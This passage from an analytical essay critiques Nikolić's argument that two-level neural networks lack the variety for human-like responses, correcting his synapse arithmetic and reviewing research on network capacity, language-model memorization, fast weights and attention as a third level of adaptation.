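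In the preprint, he estimates that at least 10<sup>48</sup> combinations are needed once appearance is included, so 10<sup>22</sup> is too small by a factor of 10<sup>26</sup>. Even with the arithmetic corrected, the three-level agent falls short by a factor of 100 for three objects and 10 billion for four.

The three-level agent does little better with language. It can cover all the five-word sentences, but adding an adverb and another adjective makes about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> seven-word sentences. By Nikolić's reasoning about the two-level brain, a three-level brain could not tell most of these apart, although people do so easily.

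Nikolić says there is room to increase the number if necessary. He assumed the sizes of the two levels, so he could choose larger ones. If each level had half of the brain's 2.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> states, their product would be about 1.4 × 10<sup>30</sup>, which would cover the corrected figure for three objects but not for four.

### Adding across synapses, multiplying across levels

Nikolić multiplies the number of synapses by the number of strengths each can have, which counts the settings of individual synapses rather than their combinations. A combination lock with three dials of ten digits each has 30 digits but 1,000 combinations. Similarly, two synapses with 24 strengths each have 24 × 24, or 576, joint settings, and every further synapse multiplies that number by 24. If the synapses are independent, 4.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> bits allow 2<sup>4.6 × 10<sup>14</sup></sup> states, a number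 with about 138 trillion digits.

The table below compares the two ways of counting, using the corrected figures for appearance. The third column gives the number of brains needed if every synaptic state stands for one situation, and the last gives the number of synapses needed if their settings combine.

| Situations to tell apart | Number | Brains needed, one situation per synaptic state | Synapses needed, settings combined |
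|---|---|---|---|
| Three-word sentences | 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> | less than 1 | 9 |
| Four objects, categories only | 10<sup>16</sup> | 4 | 12 |
| Five-word sentences | 1.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 770 | 14 |
| Three objects with appearances | 10<sup>24</sup> | 420 million | 18 |
| Four objects with appearances | 10<sup>32</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 24 |

Even the mistaken figure of 10<sup>64</sup> would take only 47 synapses. A tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's storage would make no difference to the last column. It would close the gap in the third column only for the four categories.

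Nikolić adds the synapses within a level but multiplies everywhere else. He multiplies the nouns by the verbs to count sentences, the possibilities for one object by those for the next to count scenes, and the states of one level by those of another to count the responses of a three-level agent. If he multiplied across synapses too, the two-level brain's total would exceed every demand in the preprint. If he instead added the two levels of his three-level agent, it would have 10<sup>12</sup> + 10<sup>10</sup> states, far fewer than the 10<sup>15</sup> he assigns to the two-level brain. The third level's advantage comes entirely from multiplying across levels while adding across synapses.

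The product might still be the right total if each state of the ideatheca reshapes the network to hold a new set of patterns, since the total would then be the number of sets times the number of patterns per set. But this requires the two levels to vary separately, and in Nikolić's own illustration they don't. He imagines a memory for one million characters with a loader that can load only ten books, and counts ten million states for the combination. The memory can hold only ten different texts, because choosing a book fixes every character.

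The very large number of joint settings is how many different states of memory a brain with these synapses could have, so it isn't a count of responses either. The brain is in only one of those states at any moment. With learning switched off, the synapses stay fixed, and the variety in behavior comes from how the network processes different inputs.

A fixed network can give a great many different outputs with very few connections. Nikolić claims that an artificial network with 100 billion neurons and 1,000 synapses per neuron would be too small to associate a different response with every five-word sentence. But numbering a 15,000-word vocabulary in binary takes 14 digits per word, so a five-word sentence can be encoded as 70 on/off signals. A network with 70 connections, each copying one signal to its own output unit, gives a different output for every sentence. Copying isn't understanding,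 and the example shows only that the number of synaptic states doesn't limit how many inputs a network can respond to differently. A limit on *suitable* responses would need another argument.

### The smaller errors

Several other figures in the preprint are wrong, but the errors don't affect the conclusion. The brain's supposed 4.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> bits equal about 58 terabytes, not 500. Nikolić says that a fast-changing part with 10<sup>10</sup> states would be a thousandth of the brain's memory, but by his own count it would be a hundred-thousandth.

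He also gives the number of possible texts of one million letters as 10<sup>156</sup>, which is a million to the 26th power. It should be 26<sup>1,000,000</sup>, a number with about 1.4 million digits, because each of the million letters has 26 possibilities. The error doesn't affect his point, which is only that a memory can hold many different things if its contents can change. But the example does show that he sometimes counts the states of a memory by combining its parts, as he should have done with the synapses.

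His comparison of brain sizes has a minor error and a serious one. He says a two-level brain would have to weigh 1.5 × 10<sup>7</sup> kilograms to match a three-level agent's 10<sup>22</sup> states, and that this is more than the brains of everyone alive. At 1.5 kilograms each, that is ten million brains, and more than seven billion people were alive in 2015. This error is harmless, since a computer equal to ten million brains would still be impractical. The serious error is his premise that doubling a network's variety requires doubling its size. When settings are combined, one extra bit doubles the number of states, and a synapse stores more than four bits.

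Correcting the remedy's shortfall doesn't make the two-level brain sufficient. But without a sufficient three-level agent, Nikolić has not shown that a third level is the difference between people and deep learning.

### The template argument at its strongest

A better argument than the one Nikolić printed supports a limit like his. Suppose that the right response to each input is unrelated to the right response to any other, as with the phone numbers of strangers. An agent can't work out such responses, so it has to store them. Even a yes-or-no answer takes one bit, so a memory of 4.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> bits can hold answers for at most 4.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> inputs. No algorithm can get around this, because there are 2<sup>*N*</sup> ways to assign yes or no to *N* inputs, and a memory with fewer than *N* bits doesn't have enough states to represent them all.

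On this argument, the five-word sentences exceed the brain's capacity by a factor of about 4,000, which happens to match Nikolić's "almost four orders of magnitude". If each sentence needed its own arbitrary response, the agent would have to store about 60 bits per sentence, which would take more than 200,000 brains. This version doesn't use the figure of 2.4 × 10<sup>15</sup>, because a synapse has only one of its 24 strengths at a time and the other 23 can't store templates of their own.

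Dubreuil, Amit and Brunel (2014), in *Memory Capacity of Networks with Stochastic Binary Synapses*, calculate both the largest number of patterns that networks can store in their synapses and the information stored per synapse. *Population sparseness determines strength of Hebbian plasticity for maximal memory lifetime* notes that the settings that let a network store the largest number of sparse patterns do not necessarily make the best use of its synapses. A pattern can also contain more information than a network needs to tell it from the others. So even if a brain did work by matching templates, one could not infer the number of templates directly from the number of synaptic states.

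The limit on arbitrary answers is sound, but it applies to sentences only if their meanings are unrelated. Nikolić built his 1.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> five-word sentences from 15,000 words, and someone who knows the words and how they combine doesn't need a stored answer for each sentence. People could not understand sentences by learning each answer separately, however much memory they had, because just hearing all the sentences, at one per second, would take about 58 billion years, several times the age of the universe.

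Nikolić would presumably agree, since his reason for introducing the third level is that stored templates are not enough. But the third level faces the same limit. If each of the ideatheca's 10<sup>12</sup> states set up 10<sup>10</sup> unrelated yes-or-no answers, specifying them all would take 10<sup>22</sup> bits, about 20 million times what he thinks the synapses hold. The fast mechanism must therefore work out most of what it needs from a much smaller body of knowledge and from what the agent is sensing. Nikolić describes it in much the same way, with slow learning teaching the network over many years how to make quick adjustments, and sensory input guiding each adjustment.

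A fixed network also has learned knowledge and sensory input. Nikolić needs to explain why it can't work out its responses from these the way a three-level agent does, and the calculation doesn't explain this.

This undermines his claim that no new algorithm could make a two-level agent of reasonable size succeed. He applies this claim to deep learning, Markov chains (models where the next state depends only on the present one) and Bayesian networks (models of how probabilities depend on one another). The claim would be true if every situation needed its own stored answer. But an algorithm that finds what many situations have in common lets an agent store fewer answers, and finding such regularities is the main purpose of machine learning.

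## Why a network can answer more inputs than it can store

Addition is a simple case in which a regularity replaces stored answers. A 64-bit adder, a circuit found in computer processors, adds two whole numbers of 64 binary digits each. It accepts 2<sup>128</sup> different pairs, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>. A table with a row for every pair would take about 2 × 10<sup>40</sup> bits, more than the synapses of 10<sup>25</sup> brains could hold by Nikolić's estimate. The adder needs only a few hundred logic gates, which are components that combine on/off signals.

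The circuit works the way people add on paper, one column at a time from the right. In each column it adds three binary digits, one from each number and the carry from the column before. Three binary digits have eight combinations, and five gates can handle all of them. Sixty-four copies of these five gates, each passing its carry to the next, use 320 gates and correctly add every pair of 64-bit numbers, including pairs that nobody has ever added.

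The adder can give about 3.7 × 10<sup>19</sup> different sums. That is about 15,000 times the number of informed responses that Nikolić attributes to a whole brain, and 20 times his count of five-word sentences.

A neural network can do the same job. Each unit switches on when its weighted inputs add up to at least some threshold. In each column, one unit works out the carry by switching on when at least two of the three digits are 1. A second unit receives the same three digits, each with a weight of 1, and the first unit's output with a weight of −2. It switches on when the total is at least 1. If the digits are 1, 1 and 0, the carry unit is on and the second unit gets 2 − 2 = 0, so the column correctly gives 0 and carries 1. The whole adder takes 128 units and 448 connections. Its weights never change, so it has neither learning nor fast reconfiguration.

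### Lookup and "computation on the spot"

In a footnote to *Practopoiesis*, Nikolić contrasts a lookup table, which is fast but needs a lot of storage, with "computation on the spot", which is slower but "a leaner and more flexible system". He uses the contrast to explain what an extra traverse adds. It lets a system infer the right action each time from a few general rules, when it might otherwise have to store an action for every situation. In the next footnote, he concedes that a single-traverse system could in theory hold all the knowledge it needs, but says this works well only in simple artificial environments, because real life has too many possible situations.

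The adder is a single-traverse system, and it handles far more situations than any table could list. Whether a system needs lookup therefore depends on whether the right responses follow a pattern it can calculate, not on the number of situations.

One of Nikolić's single-traverse systems, a thermostat, also calculates its responses. It subtracts the current temperature from the target and divides by three, so at 35 degrees with a target of 20 its output is −5. The same formula covers every pair of temperatures. In the same paper, he describes the anatomy of a nervous system as general knowledge of what to do across a range of inputs, and its electrical activity as specific knowledge of the present moment. By that description, a trained network with fixed connections already applies general rules to particular cases. Yet the preprint with the variety calculation treats the same kind of network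 as a set of templates.

A possible reply comes from the lookup footnote, where Nikolić says that most of the variety in computer software comes from its programmers' brains, and that an intelligent adaptive system has to manage without such help. This is a fair point about the adder, whose designers already knew how to add. But a trained network gets its weights from examples, and learning is one of the two levels that Nikolić allows a T2-agent. Whether it calculates its answers or looks them up therefore depends on what training has put into the weights, which only experiments can settle.

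### Features that combine

Deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have long emphasized distributed representations, in which a pattern of activity across many units represents each input, and each unit takes part in many different patterns. The alternative is to give every input its own unit, which is how a template works.

Nikolić supposes that a car can appear in 10 shapes, 10 sizes, 10 orientations, 10 colors and 10 patterns of shading, which makes 100,000 possible appearances. A memory that stores one template per appearance needs 100,000 templates. A network with one unit for each shape, size, orientation, color and shading pattern needs only 50 units to distinguish them all. If red cars need a special response, a connection from the "red" unit covers all 10,000 red appearances, including those absent from its training data. This works only if red means much the same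 thing whatever the car's shape and size.

Adding layers can multiply the effect. Many networks use rectifier units, which output zero until their input passes a threshold and then rise in a straight line. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into regions and applies one linear formula within each. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, found a minimum for the number of regions that a well-chosen set of weights can produce. With *n*<sub>0</sub> inputs and *L* layers of *n*<sub>1</sub>, …, *n*<sub>*L*</sub> units, each layer having at least *n*<sub>0</sub> units, it is

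(⌊*n*<sub>1</sub>/*n*<sub>0</sub>⌋ × … × ⌊*n*<sub>*L*−1</sub>/*n*<sub>0</sub>⌋)<sup>*n*<sub>0</sub></sup> × [C(*n*<sub>*L*</sub>, 0) + C(*n*<sub>*L*</sub>, 1) + … + C(*n*<sub>*L*</sub>, *n*<sub>0</sub>)].

The half-brackets mean rounding down, and C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* items from *n*.

A network with two inputs and four layers of eight units can have at least 151,552 regions. This is the product of (4 × 4 × 4)<sup>2</sup>, or 4,096, from the first three layers and 1 + 8 + 28, or 37, from the last. A single layer of 32 units could have at most 529 regions. The deep network has more connections than that layer, but a single layer of 80 units, with as many weights and thresholds as the deep network, could still have at most 3,241.

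Montúfar and colleagues compare each layer's effect to folding paper. If you fold a sheet in half three times and punch one hole through it, you get eight holes when you unfold it. Similarly, a layer can map different parts of the input space onto one another, so whatever the later layers do to one part, they do to all. But you can't choose the positions of the eight holes independently. The small network has only 240 weights and thresholds in its four layers, so it can't give each of its 151,552 regions an unrelated answer. Montúfar and colleagues suggest that this rigidity may help deep networks handle inputs they haven't seen.

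Trained networks don't come close to these numbers, though. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, studied the regions in which the same units are on, which are nearly the same as linear regions. They proved that the average number of regions at the start of training has a limit that doesn't depend on depth. Their rule of thumb for *N* units and *n*<sub>0</sub> inputs is *N*<sup>*n*<sub>0</sub></sup>/*n*<sub>0</sub>!, which gives 512 regions for 32 units and two inputs. They then trained networks to recognize handwritten digits and counted the regions on two-dimensional slices of the input space. The count changed little during training. It also stayed low when they trained networks to memorize random data, where more regions would have helped. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) similarly reports that, with a single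 input, each unit adds a constant number of regions on average.

Hanin and Rolnick conclude that current training methods may never realize the full power of deep networks. This makes the number of regions a weaker explanation of why depth helps, but networks still have plenty of variety. Real inputs have far more than two dimensions. A picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784. By the formula Hanin and Rolnick use for a single layer, 100 units with random weights divide that space into 2<sup>100</sup> regions, about 10<sup>30</sup>.

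### Why natural data suit networks

Most imaginable tasks are beyond any network that anyone could build. Suppose a network must answer yes or no to every combination of *n* on/off inputs. There are 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations, so if the answers follow no pattern, storing them takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> bits. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) point out in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* that with more than 260 inputs, the number of bits exceeds the number of atoms in the universe. Yet networks with thousands or millions of parameters can tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs.

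Lin and colleagues call this a "combinatorial swindle". An image of a million pixels, each with 256 possible shades, can take 256<sup>1,000,000</sup> forms, and a lookup table would need an entry for each. A network needs roughly 256 × 1,000,000 parameters, times a constant. This works for only a tiny fraction of possible tasks, but Lin and colleagues argue that most of the tasks people care about fall in that fraction because of the laws of physics.

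Locality and symmetry, both constraints in Ashby's sense, help a network answer more inputs than it can store. Physical influences are mostly local. A square image of a million pixels contains about 500 billion pairs of pixels but only about 2 million pairs of immediate neighbors, so a network that needs only neighboring pairs has far less to learn. Symmetry means that a cat in the left half of a photograph looks much like a cat in the right half, so the network can use the same weights for both.

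Many natural processes also build complicated things out of simpler ones in stages, and depth helps a network model them. Lin and colleagues show that four units can multiply two numbers as accurately as desired. To multiply 32 numbers, a deep network can multiply them in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on, which takes 31 multiplications and about 124 units. They prove that a network with a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output) needs at least 2<sup>32</sup> units, more than 4 billion, for the same task.

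*Why and When Can Deep* (Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues, 2016; first circulated as a preprint) gives a more general version of this result. It appeared in the same journal issue as Nikolić's 2017 article and compares networks that must approximate a function of *n* variables to within an error of ε. If the function is known only to have smoothness *m*, a network with one hidden layer needs on the order of ε<sup>−*n*/*m*</sup> units. If the function combines its variables two at a time in a hierarchy, a deep network with the same structure needs only about (*n* − 1)ε<sup>−2/*m*</sup>. With eight variables, an error of 0.1 and *m* = 1, the network with one hidden layer needs 100 million units and the deep network needs 700, ignoring constant factors.

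*Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025, with the language model GPT-5 listed as a co-author) extends the argument to every function that a computer can calculate efficiently. One can convert the function's program into a circuit of logic gates and then replace each gate with a small group of units, much as in the adder. The network's size grows only moderately with the number of digits in the input and output. So if a computer program could efficiently work out suitable responses to the situations in an adult's life, a fixed network could too.

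These theorems answer the claim that no two-level system could ever work by showing that suitable networks exist, but they don't show that training will find one. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) makes this point about the argument from physics. Even if the useful functions are a tiny part of all possible functions, that doesn't explain how a network finds the ones that recognize a dog from pixels. Poggio's partial answer is that even a simple next-word predictor can learn an efficiently computable function from examples that spell out each intermediate step, though ordinary training data often leave those steps out.

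### What a network does have to store

A network still has to store arbitrary facts, such as phone numbers, one by one. Researchers have measured how much information of this kind language models can store.

*Physics of Language Models* (2024) uses controlled sets of facts in forms like "USA, capital, Washington D.C.". It reports that language models can store 2 bits of knowledge per parameter and no more, and that rounding each parameter to 8 bits doesn't lower this capacity. By this estimate a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits, more than the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

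In a later experiment, described in *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on sequences of 64 random tokens. (Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads.) Each token came from a list of 2,048, so it carried 11 bits and a whole sequence carried 704. Because the tokens were random, there was no pattern to work out, and a model could predict them better than chance only by remembering them. The researchers measured memory by how many fewer bits it took to describe the data with the trained model's help.

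The amount each model stored rose with the number of sequences, then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 sequences. Because training is imperfect, the networks may be able to hold more than these figures.

When Morris and colleagues trained models with 32 bits of precision per parameter instead of 16, average storage rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. This gives reason to doubt Nikolić's calculation, which assumes that a synapse stores as much as its number of distinguishable strengths would allow. A 16-bit weight can have up to 65,536 values, yet in these experiments it stored only as much as a weight with about a dozen possible values could.

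*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) sums up the earlier results as a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. It also cites an estimate that memorizing every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied Morris and colleagues' random-data approach to another family of small transformers and found only 0.78 bits per parameter, so the exact figure evidently depends on the network and how it is trained. But all of these studies find or report that storage grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so Nikolić's belief that doubling the variety means doubling the network is about right for patternless knowledge.

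### A small language model and five-word sentences

These measurements allow a direct test of the claim about sentences. One of the text models that Morris and colleagues trained had about 124 million parameters, the same size as the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store about 450 million bits. Storing one bit for each of Nikolić's 1.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> five-word sentences would take about 4 billion times that capacity.

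But telling the sentences apart doesn't require storing them. This model represents its input at each position with 768 numbers, which at 16 bits each come to 12,288 bits. Giving every five-word sentence a different code takes only 61 bits. The model therefore has plenty of room to give each sentence a different internal state, though that doesn't prove it does.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) shows that two different prompts never lead a language model to exactly the same internal state. A function is injective if different inputs never give the same output, and its input can then in principle be recovered from its output. The result is less surprising than it may sound, because two internal states are the same only if hundreds of numbers all match exactly.

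The result applies only to some kinds of input. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) explains that a transformer isn't invertible for arbitrary numerical inputs, because several of its operations can turn different lists of numbers into the same result. It counts language models as invertible only for a restricted set of inputs. This restricted sense is what matters for Nikolić's claim, because sentences reach the model as tokens.

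If the injectivity result is right, a language model of ordinary size responds differently to every five-word sentence, which, according to the preprint, a far larger fixed network could not do. A transformer recalculates some of its connection strengths for each input, which may amount to a third level of adaptation, but this isn't necessary for telling the sentences apart. The simple copying network described earlier also responds differently to each one, and its connections never change.

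But telling inputs apart is much easier than responding to them well. Software that checks files for damage calculates a short code for each file, and two different files almost never get the same code. The codes distinguish the files but don't describe their contents. A good response may also require ignoring differences. An adder has to give the same answer to 2 + 5 and 3 + 4, and a person asked the time in two ways should give the same reply. So a network needs different internal states for two sentences that call for different responses, but having those states doesn't make either response suitable.

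Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Even if every token had begun a different one of Nikolić's sentences, the training text would have included only about one in 120,000 of them. A sentence picked at random from the meaningful ones would almost certainly not have been in the training text, so if tests show that the model responds to it sensibly, the model must be using what it learned from other sentences.

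### When networks memorize instead

Networks don't always learn the general rule. Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with real text, where a model can either remember particular passages or learn patterns that apply to many. When a model had enough capacity to memorize its training set, it largely did so. As the training set approached the model's capacity, predictions on new text got worse. Once the data exceeded that capacity, predictions improved quickly. The researchers suggest that a model that can no longer store each passage separately has to share information between passages, and that this produces general knowledge.

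Their results also help to show whether a model is memorizing or generalizing. They gave models the first 32 tokens of a 64-token passage and checked whether the models could complete it. Models trained on very small sets could complete every passage they had trained on. Models trained on large sets completed training passages about as often as passages they had never seen, so their successes came from general knowledge of text and not from memory of those passages.

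On this evidence, whether a network is more like a lookup table or a calculator depends partly on how much it has to learn relative to its capacity. Today's language models are trained on far more text than they could memorize. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter model could store about 3.6 gigabytes, while its training text is about 7 terabytes, nearly 2,000 times as much. Text compresses better than random tokens, but by far less than a factor of 2,000. Large models can still memorize individual passages, especially ones that appear many times in the training data.

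A network that has learned some general patterns can still fail to combine familiar parts in a new way. In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks to turn simple commands into sequences of actions. The networks learned to carry out "walk twice", "run twice", and "jump" on its own, but they almost always failed when given "jump twice", which a child who knows both words can carry out without trouble.

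Failing to apply "twice" to a new verb is the strongest kind of evidence against treating a trained network as a calculator, since a system that had learned the rule would apply it to any verb. But a lack of storage can't explain the failure, because the rule is tiny and the networks had ample room for it. In 2023 Lake and Baroni reported that a transformer trained on a long series of small artificial tasks, in which the meanings of words kept changing, could combine new words about as systematically as people did. The network learned to do this from different training, without an added level that rewires it. Nikolić's limit is supposed to hold however good the training is, so a failure that better training can remove is not an example of it.

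## A third level of adaptation, and whether language models have one

A transformer recalculates how strongly to draw on each piece of its input, while its trained weights stay the same. If this counts as a separate level of adaptation, language models already have the three levels that Nikolić considers necessary. Whether it counts depends on how he defines a level in his theory of practopoiesis.

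### From general to specific knowledge

In *Practopoiesis* (from the Greek words for action and making), Nikolić presents a theory of systems that adapt to their surroundings, from a single cell to a whole species. He orders the knowledge in such a system from general to specific. In a brain, the rules by which connections change are the most general, because they apply wherever a person grows up. Over a person's life, those rules produce a particular set of connections, which produce activity and behavior from moment to moment.

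Each step from more general to more specific knowledge is a traverse, so three levels of knowledge have two traverses between them. The specific knowledge is always a special case of the general knowledge that produced it. A system therefore can't learn anything that its most general rules don't allow. Machine learning researchers call this limit inductive bias, the assumptions that let a learner infer a rule from a few examples.

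Nikolić calls the storage that an extra traverse saves "variety relief." A system with fewer traverses has to store more in advance, which requires knowing its future needs at that point. An extra traverse therefore helps most when the recent past is a poor guide to the next few moments. It also makes the system slower, because the extra process takes time to run. Nikolić estimates that this delay ranges from hundreds of milliseconds to seconds in people.

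In the theory, adaptability and variety are separate quantities. A book contains a lot of information but has no traverses, because it never acts. By this measure, a thermostat is more adaptable than a book, and a bacterium is more adaptable than a computer.

### How to recognize a separate level

Nikolić gives three signs that a system has separate levels of adaptation:

1. Each level has units that monitor conditions, act when necessary and check the effect.
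2. Units at a lower level build or adjust those at a higher level, which can then work on their own for a while.
3. Each level gets its own kind of feedback from the environment.

"Lower" here means more general, so the brain's learning rules are lower than the behavior they make possible. The table below shows how he counts traverses. Backpropagation, in the second row, is the standard training method for neural networks, and it calculates how much each weight contributed to an error.

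| System | Traverses | What each traverse does | Feedback it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 1 | A control rule sets the heating | Room temperature |
| Network trained by backpropagation | 2 | Training sets the weights | Errors in the outputs |
| | | The weights turn inputs into outputs | The current input |
| Brain with anapoiesis | 3 | Slow learning builds long-term knowledge | Successes and failures over time |
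| | | Anapoiesis fits the network to the situation | Signs of what the situation is |
| | | The network produces behavior | What the senses detect now |

Adding layers to a network doesn't add traverses, because the units in even a hundred-layer network all turn inputs into outputs, and none of them builds another. Nikolić says the same of the visual system, where signals pass from the eye through a series of brain areas. He also counts a chain of events as one level if the environment can't influence it once it starts, as in a simple reflex.

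Hebbian learning strengthens the connection between neurons that are active together. Nikolić thinks it is unlikely to add a traverse by itself, because the timing of two neurons' signals carries little information about whether the animal's behavior worked. This matters for transformers because some of their fast changes closely resemble Hebbian learning.

### Anapoiesis

The traverse that Nikolić says AI lacks is anapoiesis, which means making again. In his account, a T2-agent can learn only one set of working rules at a time. When its situation changes, it overwrites those rules and has to relearn them if the old situation returns. A T3-agent keeps its long-term knowledge in a general form and quickly rebuilds the part it needs from a small hint. A hedgehog that leaves its shelter, crosses open ground and enters a wood has to expect different things every few steps, so it could not get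 by if it had to relearn them each time.

Nikolić uses the Wisconsin card-sorting test as an example. A person has to sort cards by color, shape or number, but the examiner never says which, only answers "correct" or "wrong", and changes the rule without warning. Since people already know how to match colors, shapes and numbers, they only have to reactivate the right rule, which Nikolić attributes to a process like anapoiesis. If the rules were strange, such as matching green cards to red ones, people would first have to learn them by trial and error, which also requires the slow learning level.

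Neural networks had already done the ordinary version of this test, some with rules written in by programmers and others with training in advance. Nikolić accepts that these networks imitate human performance and objects only that human programmers had to supply the deeper level of adaptation. By this reasoning, a network that switches rules and has learned them from its own experience should have all three traverses.

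Anapoiesis doesn't depend on lasting learning. In the variety preprint, Nikolić discusses H.M., a patient who couldn't form new long-term memories after brain surgery but could still hold a conversation and watch a film. In the three-traverse theory, H.M. lost slow learning and kept the other two traverses. Similarly, a language model with fixed weights can't learn permanently from a conversation, but this doesn't settle whether it has anapoiesis.

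### The proposed biology

Anapoiesis would have to take between about a tenth of a second and two seconds to match the speed of thought, which is slower than nerve impulses but faster than lasting changes in connections. In *Practopoiesis*, Nikolić proposes neural adaptation as the mechanism. When a stimulus stays the same, neurons typically respond strongly at first and then much less. In the cortex, this drop often happens within 100 to 200 milliseconds.

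The neurons do not seem to be tired, because tired neurons should respond even less once the stimulus disappears, and these typically respond about as strongly as they did at the start. Nikolić also cites recordings by his own group in which the responses to a stimulus disappearing carried more information about which stimulus it was than the initial responses did.

This is good evidence that adaptation isn't just fatigue, but it falls well short of showing that adaptation is how people recognize things, decide or pay attention. The theory also predicts that neurons learn when to adapt, and the paper lists the existence of such a mechanism as an open question. It further predicts that the brain stores knowledge of facts and skills mainly outside the synapses. That fits poorly with the variety calculation of the same year, which measures the brain's knowledge by counting synapses.

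In *Where is the mind within the brain?*, Nikolić (2023) proposes that metabotropic receptors and certain ion channels together briefly select part of the brain's network by controlling where signals can pass. Metabotropic receptors are proteins that respond to a chemical signal by starting a series of reactions inside the cell. Some of these reactions release G proteins, which can open the ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through the cell's membrane.

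Biologists already knew that these proteins affect how neurons process signals. The new claim is that the proteins carry out thinking, perception and decision-making by doing so. In the interview *On AI, Brain, and Mind Research*, Nikolić says the field has been slow to invest in testing the idea, so it remains a hypothesis.

A brain might also reconfigure itself without a special mechanism inside its cells. Capone (2026) describes a design in which the activity of one network encodes changes to the weights of another, and uses it to steer a simulated ant-like robot. The changes follow the same kind of gradient-based rule that engineers use for training. Capone argues that brains may implement such rules in whole circuits, because the rules need information that isn't available at a single synapse. Nikolić instead expects a mechanism that works locally within each cell. If fast adaptation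 can run on ordinary network activity, an artificial network might have it without any component resembling a G protein.

### Nikolić on gates and language models

The stateful gates that Nikolić now proposes for AI are an engineering version of the same idea. In the interview he also describes an optional fourth level, a mechanism that gradually improves the learning algorithm. His company, Robots Go Mental, has developed one such mechanism, called Guided Transfer Learning.

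In November 2024, Nikolić had demonstration code for gated networks that performed simple logical operations. The code could not yet learn, so a person had to work out the gates' settings. The code therefore doesn't test his expectation that gated systems will learn from very little data.

In the interview, Nikolić doubts that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic can ever become sustainably profitable, but he doesn't discuss attention or in-context learning. On his website, he gives a more general reason for separating brains from machines. He writes that machines turn their inputs into symbols and then manipulate them without further outside influence, while a brain keeps receiving feedback as a thought takes shape. He describes thinking as a fast kind of learning, and the brain as having learned how to learn quickly.

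### Fast weights and learning to learn

Machine learning researchers were working on networks that learn how to change quickly long before practopoiesis was proposed. In a 1992 paper, Jürgen Schmidhuber described a system of two networks. A slow network learns in the usual way and outputs changes to the weights of a fast network, which processes the input. After training, the slow network's weights can stay fixed while the fast network's weights keep changing from moment to moment.

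In 2016, Jimmy Ba, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues made a complaint much like Nikolić's. Most artificial networks had only activity, which changes with every input, and weights, which change slowly, although real synapses change at many speeds. They added a set of fast weights, *A*, to a recurrent network, a network that feeds its activity back into itself at each step. The fast weights at step *t* are

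*A*<sub>*t*</sub> = λ*A*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + η*h*<sub>*t*</sub>*h*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>T</sup>,

where *h*<sub>*t*</sub> is the list of the units' activities. The number λ is a little below 1, so old changes fade, and η sets the strength of new ones. Multiplying the list by itself gives one number for every pair of units, which is large when both are active. This is Hebbian learning.

In one experiment, networks read a string of letters and digits such as "c9k8j3" and had to give the digit that followed a particular letter. A small network with fast weights got nearly all the answers right, while ordinary recurrent networks of the same size mostly failed. Larger ordinary networks could also learn the task, so fast weights reduced the network size needed, much as Nikolić's variety relief would predict.

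Networks can also learn quickly without a separate set of fast weights. In 2016, Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind, and Yan Duan and colleagues at Berkeley and OpenAI, independently used reinforcement learning to train recurrent networks on many related tasks. At each step, the network received its previous action and reward along with its observations. The researchers then gave the trained networks new tasks and kept their weights fixed, so any improvement had to come from changes in the networks' activity.

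In one of Wang's tasks, the network could pull any of eleven levers, one of which paid well. Another always paid badly, but the amount it paid revealed which lever was the good one. The network learned to pull the badly paying lever first and then the good one. In Duan's experiments, a network that had explored a maze often found the target faster on its second attempt, though it sometimes forgot where the target was and had to search again.

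These networks plausibly have three traverses. Slow reinforcement learning gives them a general method for tasks of a certain kind. They use this method to find a strategy for the current task from its rewards, and they use the strategy to select each action. In *Practopoiesis*, Nikolić wrote that he knew of no engineered system with extensive knowledge at the level that supervises behavior. A network that has learned how to explore has some knowledge of this kind.

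One could object that the same units contain both the strategy and the method for finding it. Nikolić puts parts on the same level if they directly affect each other in both directions, as the units of a recurrent network do. Fast weights are easier to distinguish from the rest of a network because they are stored as separate numbers.

### Attention as a fast-weight update

In 2021, Imanol Schlag, Kazuki Irie and Schmidhuber showed that a simplified transformer works as a fast-weight network. In any transformer, the trained weights turn each token into three lists of numbers: a key, a value and a query. The network compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens and draws most on the values whose keys match best. Standard transformers convert the matches into proportions with a function called softmax, which the simplified version, called linear attention, leaves out.

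With linear attention, the network doesn't need to keep the earlier keys and values. It can combine them in a table of fast weights, *F*, which it updates at every token *i*. Leaving out a scaling factor, the update and the output are

*F*<sub>*i*</sub> = *F*<sub>*i*−1</sub> + *v*<sub>*i*</sub>φ(*k*<sub>*i*</sub>)<sup>T</sup>

*y*<sub>*i*</sub> = *F*<sub>*i*</sub>φ(*q*<sub>*i*</sub>).

Here *k*, *v* and *q* are the key, value and query, *y* is the output and φ is a fixed function that prepares the keys and queries for comparison.

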